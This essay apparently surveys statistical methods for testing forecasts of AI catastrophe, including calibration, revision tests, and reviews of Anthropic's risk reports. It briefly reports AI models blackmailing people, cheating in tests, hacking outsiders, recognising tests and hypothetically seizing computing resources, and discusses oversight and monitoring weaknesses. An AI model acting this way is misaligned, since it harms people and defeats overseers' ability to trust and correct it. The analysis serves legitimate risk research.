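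Because of the two-year rule, a proof published in 2026 can't count before 2028. If AI solves a prize problem too late to qualify by the end of 2027, the question about 2027 will resolve as "no", and Mayland's 2% will earn a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. Mayland answered the question as written and would deserve the score. But someone who looked only at the score might conclude that Mayland had correctly doubted what AI could do, when the forecast relied on the prize rules.

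*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, so that people can give more weight to forecasters who do well. It acknowledges that extending those weights to long-range questions is an open problem. The tournaments would test beliefs about how fast AI improves, which many arguments about catastrophe depend on, but not whether people can keep control of the resulting systems. Two forecasters who agree on every milestone could still disagree about that.

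### How an ignorant forecaster escapes rejection

Some tests can't distinguish knowledge from ignorance. In the simplest case, a person who knows nothing about an event gives it a 50% chance, and a tester using the 0.05 significance level can't reject that forecast whether or not the event happens.

A tester could respond by demanding a theory that is falsifiable in Popper's strict sense, one that rules something out. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Falsifiability*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2011, prove that this doesn't screen out ignorant forecasters either. In their model, Alice pays Bob for a theory that gives probabilities for an endless series of observations. Whatever has been observed so far, the theory must still rule out some continuation. If the data ever contradict it, Bob pays a penalty as large as Alice likes. Bob knows nothing about the subject and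 judges every plan by the data that would be worst for him.

The data could contradict any particular theory Bob picks, but he can reduce his worst-case risk by choosing one at random. Suppose Alice is about to draw a ball from an urn, and it could be any of 100 colours. Bob picks one colour at random and declares it impossible. Whatever colour Alice draws, there is a 1% chance that Bob ruled it out.

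The proof extends this trick to an endless series. For coin tosses, Bob could divide the series into a block of 10 tosses, then a block of 11, then 12, and so on. For each block, he picks one exact sequence at random and declares that it won't occur there. The first block has 1,024 possible sequences, so the chance of a contradiction there is 1/1,024, and this chance halves with each new block. All these chances add up to 1/512, or about 0.2%, however long Alice tests and whatever the coin does. If the penalty is too large for Bob to accept a 0.2% risk, he starts with longer blocks.

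Someone forecasting AI could build a perfect record by making hundreds of precise predictions about what won't happen, each with little chance of failing. Such a record is worth little unless the predictions were risky. A forecaster who claims that extinction is impossible wouldn't even need to randomise, because nobody would survive to contradict the claim.

The theorem doesn't show that real forecasters behave like Bob, or that every kind of success is so easy. Bob's theories could put almost every toss at 50%, which would earn a Brier score of about 0.25. If the coin were biased, a competitor who knew the bias would soon score better. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (2019) uses this possibility to argue that a tester can learn from comparing experts' forecasts even where testing each expert alone would fail.

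Olszewski and Sandroni also construct a test that Bob can't escape by randomising. In their version of Popper's example, Bob's theory gives probabilities for the colours of swans. Alice chooses a number m so large that, according to the theory, the first non-white swan is very unlikely to come after m or more white ones. Bob pays a penalty if it does. An expert who knows the true probabilities can take this risk for a small fee. An ignorant Bob can't protect himself, because whatever mixture of theories he uses, the first non-white swan might come so late that nearly all of them fail.

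This makes refutation useful again, but the deterrent depends on Bob being extremely pessimistic. The test also requires a series with no fixed limit on its length, so it cannot be applied to a single catastrophe.

### Paying for the ability to find out

Olszewski and Sandroni's model assumes that an expert already knows the probabilities, but in practice an expert may start out as unsure as everyone else and know how to investigate. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) shows that this difference can make a simple contract work. Alice pays Bob a fee, Bob names the outcome he thinks least likely, and he pays a penalty if it occurs. Only a real expert, rather than a charlatan, can gather information after accepting the contract and before naming an outcome.

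Their example has two possible outcomes and two rival models, each of which gives a different outcome a 75% chance. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the correct model 75% of the time. Suppose the fee is $35 and the penalty is $80. A charlatan who considers the models equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, and so expects to lose $5. An expert with the same belief can run the study and name the outcome it makes less likely. This reduces the chance of paying the penalty to 37.5%, so the expert expects to gain $5 before paying for the study. If the study costs less than $5, the expert will accept the contract and the charlatan will refuse.

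The contract doesn't deter a charlatan who is certain that one of the models is correct. Such a charlatan sees only a 25% risk of the penalty and expects to gain $15, so they accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter charlatans with every possible belief. Alice also needs to know roughly how much an expert can learn and at what cost.

Forecasts of AI benchmarks could meet these conditions, because researchers can try out current systems on similar tasks before they answer. Nobody has a pilot study of known reliability for extinction, and Alice couldn't collect the penalty. Even if she could, people who are wrongly certain that AI is harmless or that it is deadly would gladly sign.

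### Forecasting to fit the test

A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast has an even more general way to pass tests, which Vovk and colleagues call defensive forecasting. Their tester bets against each forecast, as in Shafer's method, but must reveal beforehand how much they would bet at every possible forecast. The bets must change gradually as the forecast changes.

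Suppose the tester has noticed that the forecaster's low figures have been too low and the high ones too high. The tester will therefore bet on the event if the new forecast is 20%, and against it if the forecast is 60%. The forecaster announces a figure between the two at which the tester would bet nothing. If the tester would bet on the event at every figure, the forecaster says 100%, at which a bet on the event can't make a profit. If the tester would always bet against it, the forecaster says 0%. The tester's capital never grows, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes.

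A forecaster can pass a weak test with absurd forecasts. Suppose the tester checks only whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster can say 100% whenever past forecasts have been too low on average, and 0% whenever they have been too high. After 1,000 days, the average forecast will be within 0.1 percentage points of the frequency of rain, even though the forecaster used only past forecasts and outcomes. A stricter test of calibration produces more sensible forecasts, and the tester can also check whether the forecaster uses relevant information.

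Vovk and colleagues tried one version on an artificial series of 1,000 random zeros and ones, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. The forecast probability of a one stayed close to 50% at first, fell fairly quickly when the zeros began, and rose again after the ones began. The method adjusted to both changes but could not predict either.

Such forecasts can still be useful, since people often need only probabilities that match the frequencies. The result shows that a forecaster can pass a calibration test without understanding why things happen, but not that successful forecasters of AI have only been correcting their past errors. It also shows that the guarantee depends on feedback. A forecaster may have corrected for thousands of outcomes on AI benchmarks, but no human extinction has ever provided feedback, and nobody would be alive to correct later forecasts if one happened.

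## Testing a forecast before the event

People who forecast extinction have no outcomes to learn from, but they still revise their probabilities, and many explain their reasoning. A tester can examine the revisions and the reasoning before the outcome is known.

An even simpler check is to ask for the same probability in two different ways, and some numbers fail it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes such a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100. The Institute then showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. At least one of those medians is far from the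 true risk.

### How far a forecast should move

If your probability of catastrophe is 10% today and you are sure it will be 20% next year, it should already be 20%. In general, Bayes' rule requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities you might hold next year, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. You can still think your probability is more likely to fall than rise. For example, you can expect a 90% chance of it falling from 10% to 5%, as long as you expect a 10% chance of it rising to 55%.

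An extinction forecast can fall predictably without being biased. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and thinks the risk is the same every year, the forecast for the remaining five years should be about 5.1% if humanity is alive after the first five. The forecaster can predict this fall from the start. It is balanced by a 5.1% chance that extinction happens in the first five years, which would move the forecast to 100%, but testers will only see the fall because no one would survive to see the rise. They should therefore suspect bias only if a forecast declines faster than the passing of time can explain.

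Jean Ville proved in the 1930s that if a coherent forecast starts at probability p, the chance that it ever reaches a higher level q is at most p/q. A forecast that starts at 1% therefore has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%. Across many such forecasts, about half of those that reach 50% should come true. If more than 2% of them reached 50%, more than 1% of the events would happen, and the starting figure would have been too low.

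At the 0.05 level, a tester can reject a forecast once it has risen twentyfold.

| Starting forecast | Later forecast that leads to rejection |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.38% | 7.6% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 5% | 100% |
| 10% | None |

The same limit applies to the probability of survival, so a tester could reject Yampolskiy's 99.9% if he ever lowered it to 98%.

Testing a forecast by its revisions helps with terminal events, because no one would be left afterwards to reject a low figure. If a superforecaster who once said 0.38% now said 8% for the same event and deadline, a tester could reject the forecast before the event. This is like buying a bet on the event at the first price and selling it at the second, without waiting for the outcome. But the test works only on people who revise, so someone who ignores all the evidence and says 0.38% every year will pass.

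### Changing one's mind too often

No single rise can discredit a forecast that starts at 10%, but a long series of changes can. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty at probability p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. They prove that a coherent forecaster's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people who keep changing their forecasts should, on average, be becoming more certain.

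The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecast moves from p to p′, then

squared change − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The forecaster already knows p, and the average of the possible values of p′ is p. The right-hand side is therefore zero on average.

The chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads is 25%, so a forecast of two heads starts with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the forecast falls to zero and the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. These two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the starting uncertainty.

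Suppose a forecaster's P(doom) goes from 10% to 30%, back to 10%, up to 30% and back to 10%. Each of the four changes is 0.2, or 0.04 when squared, so the movement is 0.16. That is more than the starting uncertainty of 0.09, and the forecaster ends up as uncertain as before.

A movement of 0.16 looks bad but isn't enough to reject the forecast. Markov's inequality says that a quantity that can't be negative has at most a 1/k chance of reaching k times its average. The average movement for this forecast is at most 0.09, so the inequality allows a movement of 0.16 or more up to 56% of the time. To reject the forecast at the 0.05 level, a tester needs a movement of 0.09 ÷ 0.05 = 1.8, which would take 45 changes of 20 percentage points. Augenblick and Rabin lower this threshold to 1.64, which would take 42 such changes. At one change a month, that would be three and a half years.

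A tester who chose the levels of 10% and 30% beforehand could do much better by applying Ville's limit to each swing. A rise from 10% to 30% has a probability of at most 1/3. A fall from 30% to 10% has a probability of at most 7/9, because it raises the probability of survival from 70% to 90%. Two rises and two falls therefore have a probability of at most 6.7%. A third rise would lower that limit to 2.2%, and the tester could reject the forecast.

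Too little movement is harder to detect, and a tester can't reject a single forecast because of it. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe, and who has a 50% chance of getting through a long campaign without one. His chances rise slightly each day that he avoids a gaffe. If he wins, a coherent observer's forecast will have risen from 50% to 100% in tiny steps whose squares add up to almost zero. Forecasts of survival up to a deadline follow the same pattern, because each year without a catastrophe changes the probability only slightly.

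The test also works only for probabilities. Many people revise the year in which they expect AI to surpass humans, but Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent forecaster could produce any sequence of such expected values, however erratic. A tester can't tell whether a ten-year revision is large without knowing how widely the possible dates are spread.

### What bad revisions reveal

Augenblick and Rabin examined the forecasts of more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised a lot on one question tended to do so on others, so over-revising seems to be a personal trait. Movement in the prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair came close to matching the fall in uncertainty, once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like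 trading noise.

They recommend using their main statistical test only on data with a total movement of at least 3. A forecast that starts at 10% should produce an average movement of 0.09 by the time it resolves, so a tester would need about 33 such forecasts. Collecting P(doom) forecasts from 33 people wouldn't be enough, because they all respond to the same news and none of their forecasts has resolved.

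Careless reporting can also look like overreaction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the test to AI agents and notes that random errors in reported beliefs can make a rational agent appear to revise too much. Someone whose credence stays near 15% would also appear to overreact if they said 10% in one interview and 20% in the next. Augenblick and Rabin find that small errors matter little, and suggest that large ones may be a fault worth detecting.

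If a forecast fails one of these tests, either the starting number was wrong or the forecaster updated badly. For example, someone may go from 1% to 50% after a serious AI accident. Perhaps 1% was far too low and 50% is about right, or 1% was right and the person panicked. We can't infer the true risk from the revision alone. Two people who have stayed at 0.1% and 90% for a decade would both pass, though at least one of them is badly wrong.

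Correcting a mistake can make a forecaster do worse on the test. Bayes' rule covers updating on new evidence, but people also change a probability when they find a mistake in their own reasoning. A perfectly coherent forecaster would never have made the mistake, so correcting it adds to the movement just as an overreaction would.

### Breaking the number into steps

To learn about the risk itself, people have to examine the reasoning behind the number. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, divides the question into four layers of safety, any one of which could save humanity. It estimates how likely each layer is to fail if the earlier ones have failed, then multiplies the four chances to get the probability of catastrophe.

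| Layer of safety | How it would save humanity | Evidence available beforehand | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Progress on difficult tasks | 80% |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the necessary research | Laws, treaties, control of computer chips | 75% |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | Behaviour of current systems in tests | 50% |
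| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Trials of monitoring methods | 40% |

The product is 12%. Critics can examine each of the four claims in this table separately, which they could not do if the forecaster published only the 12%.

Evidence against one of the claims doesn't necessarily refute the overall estimate. Suppose AI progresses so fast that the forecaster rules out a technical plateau and raises the chance that this claim fails to 100%. The overall estimate rises to 15%. If the forecaster also decides that alignment is going better than expected and lowers the chance that it fails to 40%, the estimate returns to 12%. Critics can fairly ask whether the forecaster had a reason for the second change or only wanted to keep the original number.

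The time frame also limits what we can conclude from the evidence. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive. Rapid progress in the 2020s is evidence against a plateau this decade, but scientists could still meet a barrier later. A ban in 2030 would save humanity only if people kept enforcing it.

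The table also makes low estimates easier to examine. If four layers are equally reliable, a total of 0.1% requires each to have no more than about an 18% chance of failing, even after the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues argue that optimists should have to defend each of these claims, because stories in which humanity survives can be as speculative as stories in which it doesn't.

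Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can produce a badly wrong forecast. titotal gives the example of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided the contest for the Republican nomination into six stages and gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. That put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at one in 64, or about 2%, but he won. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring how closely the stages were connected, since a candidate who has survived several stages is probably strong enough to survive the next. An 80% chance at each stage would have given Trump a 26% chance of winning the nomination.

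Silver's method had the advantage that a tester could reject the forecast before the final stage. The forecast gave Trump a one in 32 chance, or 3.1%, of surviving the first five stages, so once he had, a tester could have rejected it at the 0.05 level. A low estimate of extinction that specified its stages in the same way could be rejected while people were still alive. However, the tester would have rejected only the figures for the stages already past. If a forecaster then gave the final stage a 0.1% chance instead of 50%, nobody could refute that from the earlier stages alone.

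A table of steps supplies the link between laboratory findings and extinction that is missing, according to the Cosmos Institute essay. But someone still has to judge how much a laboratory result should change the chance that alignment fails, and that requires knowing what each theory of AI risk predicts about such results.

### When rival accounts predict the same history

In 2026, a Bayesian critic of stated probabilities of catastrophe argued that evidence from before the event will never settle what its probability is, even for a perfect reasoner. Suppose catastrophe has a 90% chance on one account of AI and a 1% chance on another. Someone who gives the first account a weight of 80% has a P(doom) of 72%, and someone who gives it 10% has a P(doom) of about 10%. If both accounts predict the same events right up to the catastrophe, everything people observe before then is equally likely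 under either. By Bayes' rule, the two people should keep their figures however much data they collect, so the figures would reflect only their starting assumptions.

The critic adds that people may read the same observation in opposite ways. If a new AI system finds thousands of security flaws, one person may see a dangerous ability and another a tool for fixing software. More news could then push them further apart. A third difficulty is that if "doom" means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite record can confirm it, because civilisation might still recover later, however bad things look.

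A defender of such probabilities replied with a thought experiment. Aliens on a planet that no meteor has ever hit look through their telescopes and see one the size of the Moon heading straight for them. They have no past impacts to count, but they know enough physics to work out what will happen. The defender argued that people can similarly learn a great deal about AI from what they already know about algorithms, economics and politics.

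The critic agreed that measuring the meteor's path brings the aliens' estimates together, because the aliens all accept the same theory of gravity. But people who disagree about AI disagree about which mechanism is at work, so even a lot of data won't bring their estimates together unless the rival accounts predict different data.

Two accounts may fit the past equally well because their supporters have adjusted them to fit it, but the supporters' forecasts for next year may still differ. The critic's own proposal depends on such differences. Both sides would choose an event that would have to come before the catastrophe and agree in advance which account it would favour. One of the critic's examples is an AI system that illicitly acquires $100 million worth of computing resources on its own.

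Suppose the high-risk account gives this event a 60% chance of happening by 2029 and the low-risk account gives it 3%. If it happened, the evidence would favour the high-risk account by 20 to 1. The person at 72% would move to about 89%, and the person at 10% to about 62%. If it didn't happen, the evidence would favour the low-risk account by about 2.4 to 1, and the two people would move to about 56% and 5%. They would still disagree, but either result would bring them closer together.

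### What present AI behaviour should show

Few people have stated their expectations that precisely, as a dispute over Yudkowsky's work shows. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems goals very different from human ones, and that once these systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a theory about how AI systems learn should make predictions about existing systems. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only testable predictions are about superintelligence.

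The two sides draw different conclusions from the same observations.

| Observation | Yudkowsky and Soares | Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots are usually friendly | Weak evidence about their goals, because developers trained them to seem friendly | Direct evidence against a hidden wish to kill everyone |
| Some models blackmail people or cheat in tests | What "alien drives" would produce | Rare, harmful and typically human behaviour |
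| Models act strangely when users try to trick them | A rough guide to how they would act in new circumstances | A poor guide, because future systems may not face such trickery |

Barnett and colleagues compare suspicion of friendly AI to suspicion of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The comparison supports them less than it seems to. The cookies don't distinguish a poisoner from a generous coworker, since both would bring them. People trust the coworker because they have known many others and hardly any were poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI, and people disagree about whether present systems are a fair sample of it.

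Barnett and colleagues have a stronger objection to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat the evidence as a whole. If misbehaviour supports the theory and good behaviour hardly counts against it, evidence can only strengthen the theory. Good behaviour could be weaker evidence than misbehaviour, but if misbehaviour supports the theory, good behaviour must count against it to some degree, because a theory that makes blackmail more likely must make the absence of blackmail less likely.

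One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the theory differently, arguing that dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be easy to correct, until systems are very capable, so its absence today isn't surprising. The reader also complained that when researchers produce such behaviour in a laboratory, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves little evidence that could test the theory before the catastrophe. The theory's supporters could make up for that by naming the level of capability at which they expect the behaviour to appear. Otherwise they can postpone the prediction every time a more capable system behaves well.

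The rival theory of "human drives" has a similar weakness. Humans have lied, cheated and committed genocide, so almost any misbehaviour by an AI system would fit the theory. As another reader pointed out, a single human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster for everyone else. Barnett and colleagues make a more testable claim, that developers can make AI safer by releasing it, watching for problems and fixing them. They cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which they say made OpenAI's models far more controllable. If more capable models became harder to control despite such fixes, that would count against the claim.

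An AI company that blames every incident on the test set-up makes its own claim of safety as hard to refute as the claims of doom that Barnett and colleagues criticise. According to a list of complaints by the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which its AI, Claude, hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from the letter, and its head, Dario Amodei, conceded that it could have handled the matter better.

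### Proving that a risk is very low

Engineers have long known that very low risks are hard to establish by testing. Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that must fail less than about once in a billion hours in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). To reject a failure rate of one in a billion hours at the 0.05 level, a tester needs about three billion failure-free hours. That is around 342,000 years for one copy of the software, or 342 years for a thousand copies running at once.

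Butler and Finelli argued that engineers cannot get round this by combining several less reliable programs so that disaster strikes only if all of them fail together. The calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, and nobody can verify this by testing at such low failure rates. The same problem affects layers of protection against AI. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts and are independent, both will fail together once in a million. If half of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats both, they will fail together about once in 2,000.

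According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), people who know only that a system has run for a certain time without failing should give it only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, 99% confidence that it will get through the next year requires 99 years without a failure. Anyone who claims more confidence than the record supports must rely on other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

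AI systems accumulate operating hours quickly because they run in many copies. A million copies running all year would complete nearly nine billion hours. If none of them caused a catastrophe, a tester could reject a rate of one catastrophe per billion hours. But a third of that rate would still mean about three catastrophes a year across the million copies, and one year without a catastrophe can't rule that out. The copies also share the same weaknesses, so their hours aren't independent, and a new model may behave differently from the one that ran those hours.

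Extrapolating from small disasters to large ones can also be unreliable. titotal fitted a curve to data from a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extended it to the whole human population. The result was a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism will cause extinction within 50 years, which titotal advises against taking seriously. The attacks in the data differ in size by a factor of about 1,000, and extinction would be ten million times larger than the largest of them. A slight bend in the curve could lower the estimate by a factor of 1,000, and the slope changed a good deal over the period studied.

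Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a more detailed argument for low risk, based on eight claims about the danger that its models pursue harmful goals in high-stakes settings. Three of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The report also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, or their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

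The testing nonprofit METR checked that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

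Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. In Neyman and Pearson's terms, the test may have had little power, so passing it is weak evidence of safety. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says the company removed nothing and the conclusions stayed the same.

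Jurkovic also made the forecast that compared humanity's chances up to the end of 2030 to a coin toss. The two judgements are consistent, because the review covers the models Anthropic had by July 2026 and the forecast covers the more capable ones that may follow. If the present risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, that reassurance will weaken as they improve.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the danger of AI automating research. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. By November, METR had more access to the company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.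 Such a threshold could be used to reject a claim of safety before any catastrophe happens. But if reviewers with extensive access can say only that a crossing is plausible, the company and its critics still need to agree on what would count as one.
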